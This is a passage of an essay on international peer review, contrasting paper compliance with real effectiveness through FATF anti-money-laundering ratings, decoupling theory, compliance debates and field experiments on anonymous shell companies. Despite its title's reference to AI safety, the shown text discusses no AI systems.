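# Compliance on Paper and Effectiveness in Practice: International Peer Review and Its Lessons for AI Safety

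## What international peer review is, and how paper compliance differs from effectiveness

International bodies write standards for institutions such as banks, nuclear plants and tax offices, and ask governments to put them into national law. A government can do this without the law working in practice. In the years after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, Thai banks operated under the Basel capital rule, an international standard requiring banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. In early 2002 the main Thai banks reported an average of 13.1 percent, slightly more than American banks did. However, Thai Danu Bank belonged to a Singaporean group, and Singapore's regulator made the group disclose the bank's condition under Singapore's rules for classifying bad loans. Under those rules, Thai Danu's bad loans were about five times higher. The bank was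 technically insolvent by Singaporean accounting, though solvent by Thai accounting, as Walter reported in *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?* (2004). Thailand had adopted the capital rule without the strict count of bad loans that the rule depends on.

Technical compliance is how far a country's laws, powers and institutions match what a standard requires. Effectiveness is how far the country achieves the results the standard is meant to produce. A country complies only on paper when its laws match the standard but the results do not follow.

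Peer review is a common way for states to check on each other. In *Peer Review*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Pagani defines it as a systematic assessment of one state's performance by other states, meant to help that state improve its policies and meet agreed standards. A review starts from a written standard. The state under review reports on itself, and experts from other states study the report, usually visit, and draft their findings. Delegates from all the member states then debate the draft in a plenary meeting. After publication, there is some form of follow-up, in which the state reports on what it has fixed.

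How much reviewers can find out depends on who controls each of these steps. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets global standards against money laundering, calls its peer reviews mutual evaluations, and each takes up to 18 months. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, its president appoints the assessors, and the country has no say in the choice. The burden of proof is on the country to show that its system works. It may comment on the draft, but the assessors alone decide the text and the ratings they propose. In the plenary, the other members can overrule a finding only by consensus, so the support of a few allies is not enough to change a country's rating.

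Other reviews give the state under review more control. In the OECD's reviews of foreign aid, two members act as peers, and the reviewed member starts the process by assessing itself and identifying its own strengths and good practice. Under the United Nations convention against corruption, states choose whether to publish their full country reports. The UNCAC Coalition's *Paper on good practices of anti corruption monitoring mechanisms* (2026) counts 97 states that did so in the first cycle of reviews and only 27 so far in the second. Officials who take part in an unpublished review can still learn from it, but journalists, investors and voters cannot use it. Conzelmann's chapter *Peer reviews* (2023) describes both kinds of influence at the OECD, where members learn from one another or peers and the public press a member that lags behind to improve.

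### Three bodies that check on states

FATF has about forty members, including most large economies, and similar regional bodies apply the same standards to most other countries. Its forty Recommendations set out the laws and institutions a country needs to counter money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. FATF trains experienced national experts from other countries as assessors. They first review the country's laws, mostly on paper, and then visit to assess how effective its measures are in practice. FATF now treats effectiveness as the main component of an evaluation because experience showed that having the laws was not enough.

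Most of the world's states belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the measures by which the agency checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that the agency carries out both routine and special inspections itself. This is inspection by professional staff, not peer review, but the comparison is useful because inspectors and peer reviewers both have to find out whether a state's account of itself is true. The process also ends in a similar way, with a board of member governments deciding what to do about a breach. Nuclear inspection also shows how much a permanent staff with measuring instruments adds, and where it stops adding anything. Before 1991, for example, inspectors in Iraq checked only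 the sites that Iraq had declared.

The OECD is a group of roughly forty countries, most of them rich, that runs dozens of peer reviews a year on subjects from aid to the environment. Two of its review systems matter here. The parties to its Anti-Bribery Convention, some of them from outside the OECD, examine whether each party has outlawed bribing foreign officials and whether it prosecutes companies that pay such bribes. A much larger forum on tax examines whether governments can obtain information about money that foreigners hold in their countries, and whether they share it with the tax authorities in those foreigners' home countries. In both systems, officials from other countries conduct the reviews with support from a permanent OECD secretariat.

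### From a law to a harm prevented

At least four steps connect a standard to the good it is supposed to do: a legislature passes a law, officials and firms act because of it, their actions produce a result, and the result prevents some harm. The table shows these steps for money laundering and where each kind of measurement applies.

| Link | Example | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A statute obliges banks to report suspicious customers | Ratings of technical compliance |
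| Activity | Banks file reports and police open cases | Statistics, which assessors use as evidence of effectiveness |
| Result | Courts convict launderers and confiscate their money | Ratings of effectiveness |
| Harm prevented | Less fraud, drug trafficking and corruption | No rating; only separate research |

Reviews of foreign bribery cover the law and prosecutions. They cannot measure how many bribes companies still pay, because neither side of a bribe reports it. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can measure the material at a plant and check directly whether it is still there, regardless of the national law on nuclear accounting. This is a strong test of the result at that plant, but it does not cover plants the state has kept secret.

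For a long time, ratings of countries' efforts against money laundering mostly measured compliance on paper. The American Bar Foundation's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) examined the round of evaluations before the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) adopted its current method. It concluded that assessors had looked almost entirely at formal compliance and at whether countries appeared to be running the required programmes. It also found that FATF had never shown that complying with its standards made its goals more likely to be achieved, and had relied instead on the idea seeming plausible.

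There is still little evidence for the last link. In 2020 the Central Bank of The Bahamas held a conference for researchers on this question, and the convenor wrote in its *Conference Proceedings* (2020) that no paper or discussion had produced persuasive evidence that the rules, as countries now apply them, reduce the underlying crime or recover much illicit money. As the central bank of an offshore financial centre, the host has its own reasons to be sceptical of these rules, and a lack of evidence at one conference does not prove that the rules have no effect. But nobody has a good measure of how much money criminals launder, so nobody can say with confidence that the amount has fallen.

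An agreement can fail to achieve its purpose even when every party complies with it. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give the example of the international whaling convention. Its parties kept fully to the quotas its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. A reviewer who checked each country's catch against its quota would have found every country compliant.

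### Decoupling

Sociologists called such gaps "decoupling" before treaty scholars took an interest in them. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why schools, hospitals and public agencies have elaborate formal structures that staff often ignore in their daily work. They argued that an organisation gains legitimacy and resources by having the structures society expects, whether or not they improve its work. Because the expected structure and the work conflict, the organisation decouples them by keeping the structure while letting the work proceed separately. It also avoids collecting data that would show the gap. They wrote that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. Inspection continues as a ceremony, because a real inspection would put the inconsistency on record.

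Meyer and Rowan did not think of this as fraud, because people inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith. That assumption often helps the work get done. Their theory was about organisations in modern societies, and others later applied it to governments and treaties. It is easy to extend in this way, because a government can win standing with investors and foreign ministries by passing the expected law. Reviewers who ask for the text of the law but never for the number of convictions are taking part in the ceremony.

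In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguished two gaps that the older idea of decoupling had treated as one. In the familiar kind, policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, sometimes at great expense, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. Thai Danu's capital ratio is an example of the first, and the whaling quotas are an example of the second. Stricter enforcement can close a gap between policy and practice, but it does not help with means-ends decoupling and may make things worse, since it commits people more firmly to a measure that does not work. Means-ends decoupling is most common in fields where outsiders can hardly see what people are doing or measure the results, such as money laundering and secret weapons programmes.

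Walter (2008), in *Governing finance*, applies the idea to states. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, the rich countries promoted "best practice" standards for banks, accounting and company governance, and pressed the crisis countries to adopt them. Walter studied Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand and found varying degrees of "mock" compliance, his term for compliance that was cosmetic. Real compliance would have been very costly for firms, many of them family-owned and in deep trouble after the crisis, and governments found it politically hard to impose.

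In his earlier paper, Walter explained that a standard can fail because the legislature rejects it, because the government enacts it but quietly declines to enforce it, because the agency in charge lacks skill or honesty, or because firms ignore it. He argued that governments under outside pressure will choose formal compliance without the substance when real compliance costs the private sector a lot and outsiders cannot easily check it. Eight of the ten major East Asian economies met a standard for publishing economic data, which is cheap for firms and easy to check. None of the ten had fully adopted international accounting standards, which are costly and hard to check. This comparison is only suggestive, because it concerns open failure to adopt a standard rather than hidden noncompliance, and because the costlier standard was also the harder one to check, so the two effects cannot be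 separated. Bank capital figures are better evidence of a hidden gap between formal and real compliance. Indonesian banks reported an average capital ratio of 19.3 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for American banks, yet the rating agency Moody's placed the Indonesian banks in its lowest category for financial strength. Walter classed anti-money-laundering rules with bank supervision as expensive to follow and hard for outsiders to verify.

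He also pointed out that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which judged whether countries met the standards, had reason to overlook failures too. If they had announced that a country's banks were short of capital, they might have set off a run on those banks and soured their relations with the government. Peer reviewers are in a similar position, since the government they criticise this year may later supply the assessors who review their own country.

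### Why states fall short

Much of the argument about compliance since the 1990s is about whether states that fall short cannot do better or do not want to. Chayes and Chayes took the more forgiving view. They assumed that states generally mean to keep their agreements, and acknowledged that no statistics could confirm or refute this. They argued that governments spend years negotiating treaties, and that once a rule exists, bureaucracies follow it by routine. In their view, deliberate violation is rare, and apparent violations usually have more ordinary causes.

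One cause is ambiguity. Negotiators often settle a disagreement with wording that each side can read its own way, and reasonable lawyers then differ over what it requires. Another is time, since a treaty may demand social or economic changes that take years. The cause that matters most for peer review is capacity. Any state can refrain from testing a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere. But to carry out a treaty on sulphur emissions, a government has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes a statute, detailed regulations, engineers, inspectors and money. It may be formally in compliance once it has passed the statute. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of the parties had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing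 countries that could not report the data without technical help.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high but denied that it meant much. If states mostly sign agreements that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, they will comply without any threat of punishment, and nobody can tell from their record how they would behave under a demanding rule. The paper compares this to a school orchestra that switches to easier pieces after its rehearsal time is cut. A school board member counts the wrong notes at its concerts, finds as few as in a rival district that still pays for rehearsals, and wrongly concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money.

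These critics define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. They argue that deeper agreements need stronger punishment, and illustrate this with a model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs. In any single period each country gains by cheating, and as the agreed cuts grow, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, both countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the payoffs assumed in the model, so the general pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

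They found the same pattern in trade. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could block the panel's report, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also reversed the rule, so that a report now stands unless every member rejects it. (FATF protects its assessors' ratings with a similar rule.) Some violations are also plainly deliberate. Between the wars, the naval powers could easily understand and meet a limit on the size of warships, yet Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

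Both sides of the argument cite the Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues pointed out that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before ratification, so the treaty may have only formalized what producers were going to do anyway. Chayes and Chayes considered a modest start good design. The first ozone convention, in 1985, contained no substantive obligations, the protocol two years later called for a 50 percent cut, and by 1990 the parties had agreed to a complete phase-out. The main difficulty for Downs and colleagues was the large arms reductions at the end of the Cold War, which were deep and had little enforcement behind them. They replied that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the treaties.

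Capacity is also harder to observe than either side acknowledges. As Walter noted, a government that has promised reforms to a lender has good reason to say that it tried and could not deliver. It can create that inability by underfunding the responsible agency, so an underfunded financial police force may reflect either a lack of money or a deliberate choice.

Still, the two accounts lead to different expectations, which the cases that follow can test. If Chayes and Chayes are right, failures should be most common in poor countries and under vague rules, and they should decrease with time, training, money and clearer drafting, without much need for threats. Rich countries with competent officials should mostly turn clear laws into results. If Downs and his colleagues are right, compliance should look best where the standard requires least, and it should get worse as the standard becomes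 more demanding unless the penalties also increase. Capable governments should fall short too, wherever real enforcement would hurt firms or interests they want to protect. Exposure alone should do little, because a state considering cheating cares about what other states will do once they know. The most informative cases are therefore rich countries that have enacted a clear rule but do not enforce it, and poor countries whose results improve after they receive help and before anyone threatens them.

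## The Financial Action Task Force: rating laws and results separately

In February 2013 FATF's members adopted a new methodology for evaluating countries. Under the old one, a country received one set of grades, for the Recommendations, and a government could do well by passing laws and setting up agencies. The new methodology kept the grades for law and added a separate set for effectiveness. FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* says the emphasis on effectiveness is meant to ensure that countries use the laws they pass.

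Grading laws and results separately also lets readers see the gap between them. With a single grade, a well-drafted statute could offset a lack of prosecutions without readers knowing.

### How an evaluation works

Each of the 40 Recommendations covers a subject such as record keeping, extradition or the powers of bank supervisors. Assessors compare a country's laws and institutions with the text of the standard and decide how serious any shortcomings are.

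The 11 Immediate Outcomes describe what a working system would achieve. In FATF's fourth round of evaluations, which began in 2013, the first four outcomes were that a country understands its risks, cooperates with other countries, supervises banks and other firms, and gets those firms to check their customers and report suspicious transactions. Another four covered the ownership of companies, the use of financial intelligence, the prosecution of launderers and the confiscation of criminal money, and the remaining three covered the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction.

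| Grade for a Recommendation | Shortcomings in the law | Grade for an Immediate Outcome | How far the country achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | High | To a very large extent; minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | To a large extent; moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | To some extent; major improvements needed |
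| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Not at all, or negligibly; fundamental improvements needed |

FATF treats the top two grades on each scale as satisfactory. Whether a country's effectiveness rating is satisfactory therefore depends on the assessors' judgement of whether its results are "substantial" or only "moderate".

Assessors judge each outcome against the risks the country faces. If corruption and drug trafficking produce most of a country's dirty money, the assessors look for laundering cases that involve those crimes. The grades therefore do not rank countries by how much money criminals launder there. A large financial centre has to do far more than a small economy to earn the same grade.

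In Canada's latest evaluation, the assessors studied written evidence and then visited in November 2025. FATF's members discussed and adopted the report at their plenary in June 2026, and FATF published it on 29 September after a further check for quality and consistency. Members can overrule the assessors only by consensus, which makes it hard for a country's allies to soften a harsh rating but also makes it hard to lower an overly generous one.

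### What the 2022 stocktake counted

In April 2022 FATF published its first public summary of results under the two-part system, based on reports on 120 of the 205 countries due for evaluation (FATF, 2022). According to the executive summary, 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012.

That wording suggests that about three in four countries had the required laws, but the note to the chart behind the figure describes an average of ratings. On that reading, the average country was compliant or largely compliant with about 30 of the 40 Recommendations, and the figure does not show how many countries satisfied nearly all of them.

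The matching figure for effectiveness is 21 percent, which appears in the same chart but not in the executive summary. The average country was rated high or substantial on only a little over two of the 11 outcomes. Averaging the report's results for each outcome gives about 22 percent, which supports reading both headline figures as shares of ratings. FATF members scored 85 percent on law and 43 percent on effectiveness, while countries that belong only to the regional bodies scored 73 and 14 percent.

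The gap between 76 and 21 percent is partly due to timing. FATF updated the legal ratings when countries fixed their laws after an evaluation, but it did not update the effectiveness ratings. On the legal rating for assessing risk, about half of the countries met the Recommendation when they were evaluated, and three-quarters did after follow-up. Some countries may also have become more effective since their evaluations, but the stocktake would not show it.

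The rise from 36 percent is also an imperfect comparison, because both the set of countries and the standard changed. The report's comparisons with the previous round generally draw on 176 countries, which assessors had judged against an older standard from 2003. Even so, the change in some areas is too large for definitions alone to explain. For example, the share of countries with adequate rules for supervising lawyers, estate agents and other businesses outside finance rose from 6 to 42 percent.

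Of the 120 countries in the stocktake, 97 percent had a low or moderate rating for prevention in the private sector. Only about 10 percent had an effective system of supervision, although almost 90 percent had given their supervisors adequate legal powers. In 59 reports that FATF sampled for closer reading, supervisors' penalties had little or no effect in 59 percent of cases.

The figure for prevention doesn't show the difference between banks and other businesses, because the fourth round graded them together. A country could get a poor grade because of its lawyers even if its banks did their job. In the same sample, banks were reporting suspicious transactions in line with the country's risks in 72 percent of countries, while lawyers and notaries were doing so in 6 percent.

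The table shows the share of countries rated high or substantial on nine of the outcomes. The next section covers the other two, prevention in the private sector and the ownership of companies.

| Outcome | FATF members | Members of regional bodies only |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with other countries | 86% | 42% |
| Understanding risks and coordinating policy | 83% | 19% |
| Prosecuting the financing of terrorism | 71% | 25% |
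| Using financial intelligence | 58% | 18% |
| Stopping the financing of weapons of mass destruction | 48% | 18% |
| Confiscating criminal money | 39% | 12% |
| Prosecuting money laundering | 32% | 1% |
| Keeping funds from terrorists | 32% | 9% |
| Supervising firms | 17% | 7% |

FATF members, which are mostly large economies, did better on every measure. Chayes and Chayes would expect this, since they attribute most failures to a lack of capacity. FATF also found that few officials who pursue money laundering have adequate financial investigation skills, and that more than half of the countries were assessing their risks for the first time.

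But capacity does not easily explain the differences within the first column. Most members could prosecute people who finance terrorism, yet fewer than a third were effective at prosecuting money launderers, which takes many of the same skills. FATF and its members treated terrorist financing as urgent after the terrorist attacks of 2015. Members also scored best on cooperation and risk assessment, where officials do most of the work, and very poorly on supervision, which costs private firms money. Walter's account of mock compliance predicts this pattern. However, laundering cases can also be harder to prove, especially when the money crosses several borders, so the comparison does not rule out capacity as an explanation.

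### What changed in the fifth round

FATF began its fifth round of evaluations in 2024, using a methodology it adopted in 2022. Previous rounds lasted about ten years on average, and this one should take six. A government that receives a poor rating will therefore face its next evaluation sooner, and published ratings will be less out of date.

The assessors now spend an extra month at the start working out where a country's main risks lie. They reassess its legal compliance only where something relevant has changed, which leaves more time to assess effectiveness. FATF says it wants to stop countries from concentrating on low-risk areas, where investigations and convictions are easier.

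FATF also rearranged the outcomes. The third now covers the supervision of banks and other financial firms, as well as those firms' own preventive work. The fourth does the same for lawyers, estate agents and other businesses outside finance. This fixes the problem of banks and lawyers sharing one grade, but a country's new grades on these outcomes are not directly comparable with its old ones.

The follow-up process has changed the most. FATF's president now sends each country's responsible minister a roadmap, a short list of the actions that would most reduce the country's main risks. The country has three years to complete all or most of each action and to fix the weak parts of its law. If it fails, it automatically faces further measures, such as a public statement of concern (FATF 2022). Under the stocktake's outline of the new procedures, FATF would also send a high-level mission to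 find out whether the government is politically committed. A very poor evaluation can put a country on the grey list, which a later section covers.

A deadline and an automatic response make it harder for a government to ignore a bad report. But a government can complete a roadmap action, such as creating a prosecution unit, without convicting more launderers. Assessors will have to check what the unit does, or the roadmap could become another checklist.

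### Nine countries under the new rules

The first results show that a country's legal score can be a poor guide to the rest of its evaluation. The table below includes seven countries from the ratings that FATF (2026) updated on 26 May, and two from later evaluations, FATF's *Canada* and FATF's *Türkiye* (2026). It shows the number of Recommendations on which each country is rated compliant or largely compliant, and the number of outcomes on which it is rated high or substantial.

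| Country | Recommendations (of 40) | Outcomes (of 11) | Prosecuting money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 39 | 10 | Substantial |
| Italy | 36 | 8 | Substantial |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 | Substantial |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 | Moderate |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 | Moderate |
| Canada | 36 | 6 | Moderate |
| Austria | 39 | 3 | Moderate |
| Türkiye | 38 | 3 | Moderate |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 | Moderate |

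Of the nine countries, only Belgium is near the bottom on both legal compliance and effectiveness. Among the other eight, a higher legal score does not go with more effective results. Malaysia has a perfect legal score and passed six outcomes, while Italy passed four fewer Recommendations but eight outcomes. Austria and Latvia have the same legal score, with one partly compliant Recommendation each, but Latvia was rated high on its use of financial intelligence and on confiscation, while Austria was rated moderate on both.

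The law on money laundering gives the clearest example. All nine countries are compliant or largely compliant with the Recommendation that requires them to make laundering a crime. Only Latvia, Italy and Serbia are rated substantial for investigating and prosecuting it, and none of the nine is rated high. Canada is fully compliant on the offence, but FATF told it to strengthen the investigation and prosecution of sophisticated laundering cases, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada should strengthen prosecution of sophisticated financial crime, global watchdog says* (2026). Businesses outside finance are also a weak point. Only Singapore is rated substantial for that sector, and the other eight countries are rated moderate.

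Türkiye repaired its laws after its 2019 evaluation, but its results improved less. By 2023 it was compliant or largely compliant with 39 of the 40 Recommendations, according to FATF's *Türkiye* (2023). It passed three outcomes in 2026, up from two in 2019. Its two low ratings, on keeping funds from terrorists and on weapons financing, both rose to moderate, which is still below the pass mark.

The sample is only nine countries, and it is not random, because FATF schedules evaluations partly by risk and by the time since the last one. The seven FATF members among them passed 45 percent of their outcomes, close to the 43 percent for members in the 2022 stocktake, but the countries and the methodology differ, so we cannot infer a trend from these figures.

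Different bodies also carried out the evaluations. The International Monetary Fund led Austria's, which the FATF plenary adopted (FATF, 2026). MONEYVAL, the regional body of the Council of Europe, evaluated Latvia and Serbia, which together passed 17 of their 22 outcomes. Those two countries may have better systems, or MONEYVAL's assessors may have been more lenient, but nine evaluations are too few to tell. The next section discusses FATF's 2026 evaluation of the United States.

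### Do the ratings measure effectiveness?

The effectiveness ratings add information, since Austria and Latvia would look almost identical without them. They are also evidence against the suspicion that governments use peer review to flatter one another. In the fourth round, FATF's members adopted reports that gave their own group failing ratings on more than half of the outcomes.

Critics accept that the ratings go beyond the law but doubt that they measure effectiveness. These critics include the policy researcher Ronald Pol, as well as Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter, who wrote the American Bar Foundation study. They object that the system doesn't measure how much laundering a country prevents, and that assessors rely on case counts and on how well a country presents its work.

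FATF's own description of its ratings supports the first objection. In the conclusion of its stocktake, FATF says that the ratings cover how well countries deliver "actual outputs", such as investigations, prosecutions, convictions and asset recovery cases. These are ambiguous evidence of success. If convictions for laundering double, the police may have improved, or there may be twice as much laundering. Confiscations have the same problem. FATF also concluded, from a limited sample, that countries recover only a very small fraction of criminal money.

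The standard for prevention partly assumes that preventive measures work, which it should test. In the fourth round, a country did well on this outcome if its banks and other firms checked customers, kept records and reported suspicious transactions in proportion to their risks. The rating did not depend on whether those measures deter criminals. If they do not, a country could earn a high rating for an expensive policy that fails. This is means-ends decoupling, and an assessor who follows the methodology correctly would miss it.

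About half of the 120 countries passed on international cooperation, one of the best results in the stocktake. Yet FATF found that the cooperation did not match what countries reported elsewhere about cross-border investigations and recovered assets, and it suggested that current cooperation was having no impact on successful investigations. Assessors had found officials answering requests from abroad, which is worthwhile, but the requests rarely seemed to lead to money laundering convictions or recovered money.

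FATF changed its rules in response to the second objection, about counts of cases. Many of the cases countries reported in the fourth round involved self-laundering, in which criminals handle the proceeds of their own crimes, often with small sums and simple methods. Countries rarely reported many cases against professional launderers, who move large sums for other criminals and are much harder to catch. In the fifth round, a country can no longer expect a better rating for a list of minor self-laundering cases. This removes one way to improve a rating without addressing the main problem, but assessors still have to decide how many serious cases are enough given a country's size and risk.

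The influence of presentation is harder to remove, because the country bears the burden of proof. A ministry that keeps poor records may be unable to prove what its agencies did. The stocktake found that police and regulators often help foreign colleagues informally and leave no record for assessors to examine. It advised countries to record such help, partly to improve their performance indicators.

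Countries also prepare for the visit. In FATF's sample of 59 reports, nearly two-thirds of countries had finished their risk assessment in the year before the assessors arrived, and about a third of those had finished it in the last six months. An approaching evaluation evidently prompts governments to complete the assessment. But an assessment that is a few months old can hardly have changed what police and supervisors do, and FATF gave this as one reason countries scored low despite having an assessment.

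Another problem is that FATF has long relied on evidence from governments, regulators, banks and the regulated professions, all of which have an interest in a good result. RUSI's *Opening the Door*, a 2026 commentary from a London security think tank, criticises this reliance and the closed meetings in which members settle the reports. It points out that the United Kingdom came out "best in class" in 2018 while remaining an attractive hub for illicit finance. The rating may still be correct, because a country with a huge financial sector could respond well to its risks and still attract a lot of dirty money. A good rating therefore does not mean that little laundering takes place.

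In the stocktake, FATF defends its system by arguing that most other international standard-setters assess only whether countries comply on paper. It also credits its evaluations with pushing governments to change, and the legal record supports this claim. There is much less evidence that the evaluations reduce crime. In October 2026 the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, which includes public authorities, banks and civil society groups, reported in *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* that compliance costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while recorded confiscations remain small and nobody measures the preventive effect.

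The ratings are best understood as expert judgements of whether a country uses its laws. FATF could not replace them with a better measure without a reliable estimate of the amount laundered, but it could draw on evidence from people with less at stake in the result.

The United Kingdom is trying this in its own evaluation. In June 2026 FATF's secretariat trained researchers and civil society groups in London to submit evidence directly to the assessors, the first time it had done so for a country under evaluation. RUSI has set up a group to contribute, so it is not a neutral judge of the idea. The assessors plan to visit in June 2027, and their report should show whether the outside evidence changed any ratings.

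## Anonymous companies: the ownership rule, a field experiment and the US register

Long before FATF trained anyone to submit outside evidence, researchers were gathering it on FATF's rule about company ownership. They posed as customers who wanted an anonymous company.

A shell company has no staff and no business of its own. Many people use one for ordinary reasons, such as holding a building or a patent, but a corrupt official can also use one to hide a bribe. He pays a company-formation firm to register the company, and the firm may supply a nominee, who signs as director or shareholder on his behalf. The bribe then goes into the company's bank account. An investigator who traces the payment will find the company, and in the register she will find the nominee's name or the formation firm's address. If the firm never checked who its customer was, she can't trace the bribe to him. The official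 can make her work harder by having a company in a second country own the first, since she then has to ask a foreign government for help.

Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then FATF's president, called shell companies the "getaway car" of financial crime, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Financial crime watchdog calls for countries to come clean on shell companies* (2025).

FATF's Recommendation 24 requires each country to ensure that its authorities can quickly get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on the beneficial owners of companies, meaning the people who ultimately own or control them. Recommendation 25 covers trusts and similar arrangements. For years a country could meet Recommendation 24 by running a register, making companies keep the information, or relying on what banks and other firms had collected about their customers. In March 2022 FATF tightened the rule. Companies must now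 hold the information, and a public body must hold it too unless the country has an equally efficient alternative.

Few countries had met even the older version of the rule. In its 2022 stocktake, FATF found that 52 percent of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws on company ownership, but only 9 percent were substantially effective in practice. So at most about one in six of the countries with adequate laws was substantially effective.

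Information about who owns a company starts with the owner, and an owner with something to hide has the most reason to lie. Assessors can read the law and count the entries in a register, but they cannot easily tell whether the entries are true. They also rarely see how a formation firm responds to a suspicious customer.

### Asking for a company under an invented name

For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wrote that he and his associates wanted to set up a company, limit their taxes and keep the matter confidential, and asked which identity documents the firm would need.

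The researchers compared the replies with FATF's standard. A firm complied if it asked for properly certified identification, such as a notarised copy of a passport, and partly complied if it would accept an ordinary copy. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all.

The study was also an experiment, because the researchers assigned different versions of the email to firms at random. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In another, he came from a country known for corruption and worked in government procurement. In a third, he came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions kept the baseline consultant but mentioned FATF's rules, mentioned the penalties for breaking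 them, or offered the firm extra money to skip the paperwork. Because of the random assignment, differences in the replies are good evidence of the effects of the added details.

Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering firms more money made them much less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms were warier of a customer who might be financing terrorism, but signs of corruption deterred them much less. Two journal articles, *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (2013) and *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (2015), report parts of this work.

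The researchers calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered an untraceable company. The number was about 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries, and about 8 in rich countries outside the havens. Firms in the United States and Britain did worse than those in places with a reputation for secrecy, such as the Cayman Islands and Jersey.

That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, since the researchers could not assign firms to countries at random. Still, it fits poorly with Chayes and Chayes's emphasis on capacity, because the developing countries did better than the rich ones. Ignorance of the rules also does not seem to have been the main problem, since the reminders made little difference. A more likely explanation for the havens' results is that foreign governments had pressed them for years to license and inspect their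 formation firms, while few governments could put similar pressure on the United States.

The experiment's emails alone could not show whether a firm that ignored FATF's standard was also breaking its own country's law. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) rated the country non-compliant on the Recommendation to require lawyers, company-formation firms and similar businesses to identify their customers. For most American firms, the experiment therefore exposed a missing law. British formation firms already had a legal duty to check customers, so those that failed to do so were not following existing law.

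### What the emails can and cannot establish

An offer by email is only the first step in buying a company. Some firms that asked for no identity documents at first might have wanted a passport before taking payment. When a firm did not reply, the researchers could not tell whether it had found the email suspicious or the email had gone to a spam folder. Sharman had partly dealt with the first problem in an earlier, much smaller study, *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* (2010), by buying several companies. He too found it easier to get one in large rich countries than in the classic havens.

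The results for the risky profiles are ambiguous, because a firm that turned away a customer from Yemen or Pakistan may have been following the rules on risk or may have been prejudiced against people from those countries. The experiment's results are also more than a decade old, and many countries have since changed their laws.

The ethical objection is that the researchers lied to thousands of firms and took up their time without consent. They argued that an honest survey could not have answered the question, because firms would have behaved differently if they had known who was writing. A university ethics board approved the design. The researchers did not name individual firms, and each firm lost only a few minutes on an enquiry that led to no business. That seems justified by the evidence gained about a rule that affects serious crime, though it would be harder to justify if many teams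 sent such emails every year. An international body that wanted to use the method routinely could ask its members to agree to it in advance, as shops do when they know that inspectors will send in under-age customers to buy alcohol.

A shell company is of little use to a launderer without a bank account, so the same researchers then tested banks. For *Banking Bad?*, they wrote to thousands of banks around the world asking to open company accounts, and varied how risky the customer looked. FATF expects banks to take a "risk-based approach", which means looking harder at customers who are more likely to be criminals. The banks barely distinguished between risky and safe customers.

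Like the test of the formation firms, this one covered only the first contact, and a bank may look much harder at a customer who turns up to sign the forms. But the result is relevant because many countries have relied on banks, instead of a register, to tell police who owns a company. That only works if the banks look hardest at the companies most likely to hide their owners.

### The United States builds a register

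The United States had relied for decades on banks and investigators to identify the owners of companies. Its states register companies, and most have never asked who the beneficial owners are. In 2016 FATF rated the country non-compliant on Recommendation 24 and gave it a low rating on the matching outcome, the transparency of company ownership. The assessors thought federal authorities understood well how criminals used complex company structures but lacked a law that gave them the owners' names in time.

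The Corporate Transparency Act became law on 1 January 2021 after both chambers of Congress overrode President Trump's veto. According to *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued the detailed rule in September 2022. From 1 January 2024, tens of millions of American and foreign companies had to report their beneficial owners.

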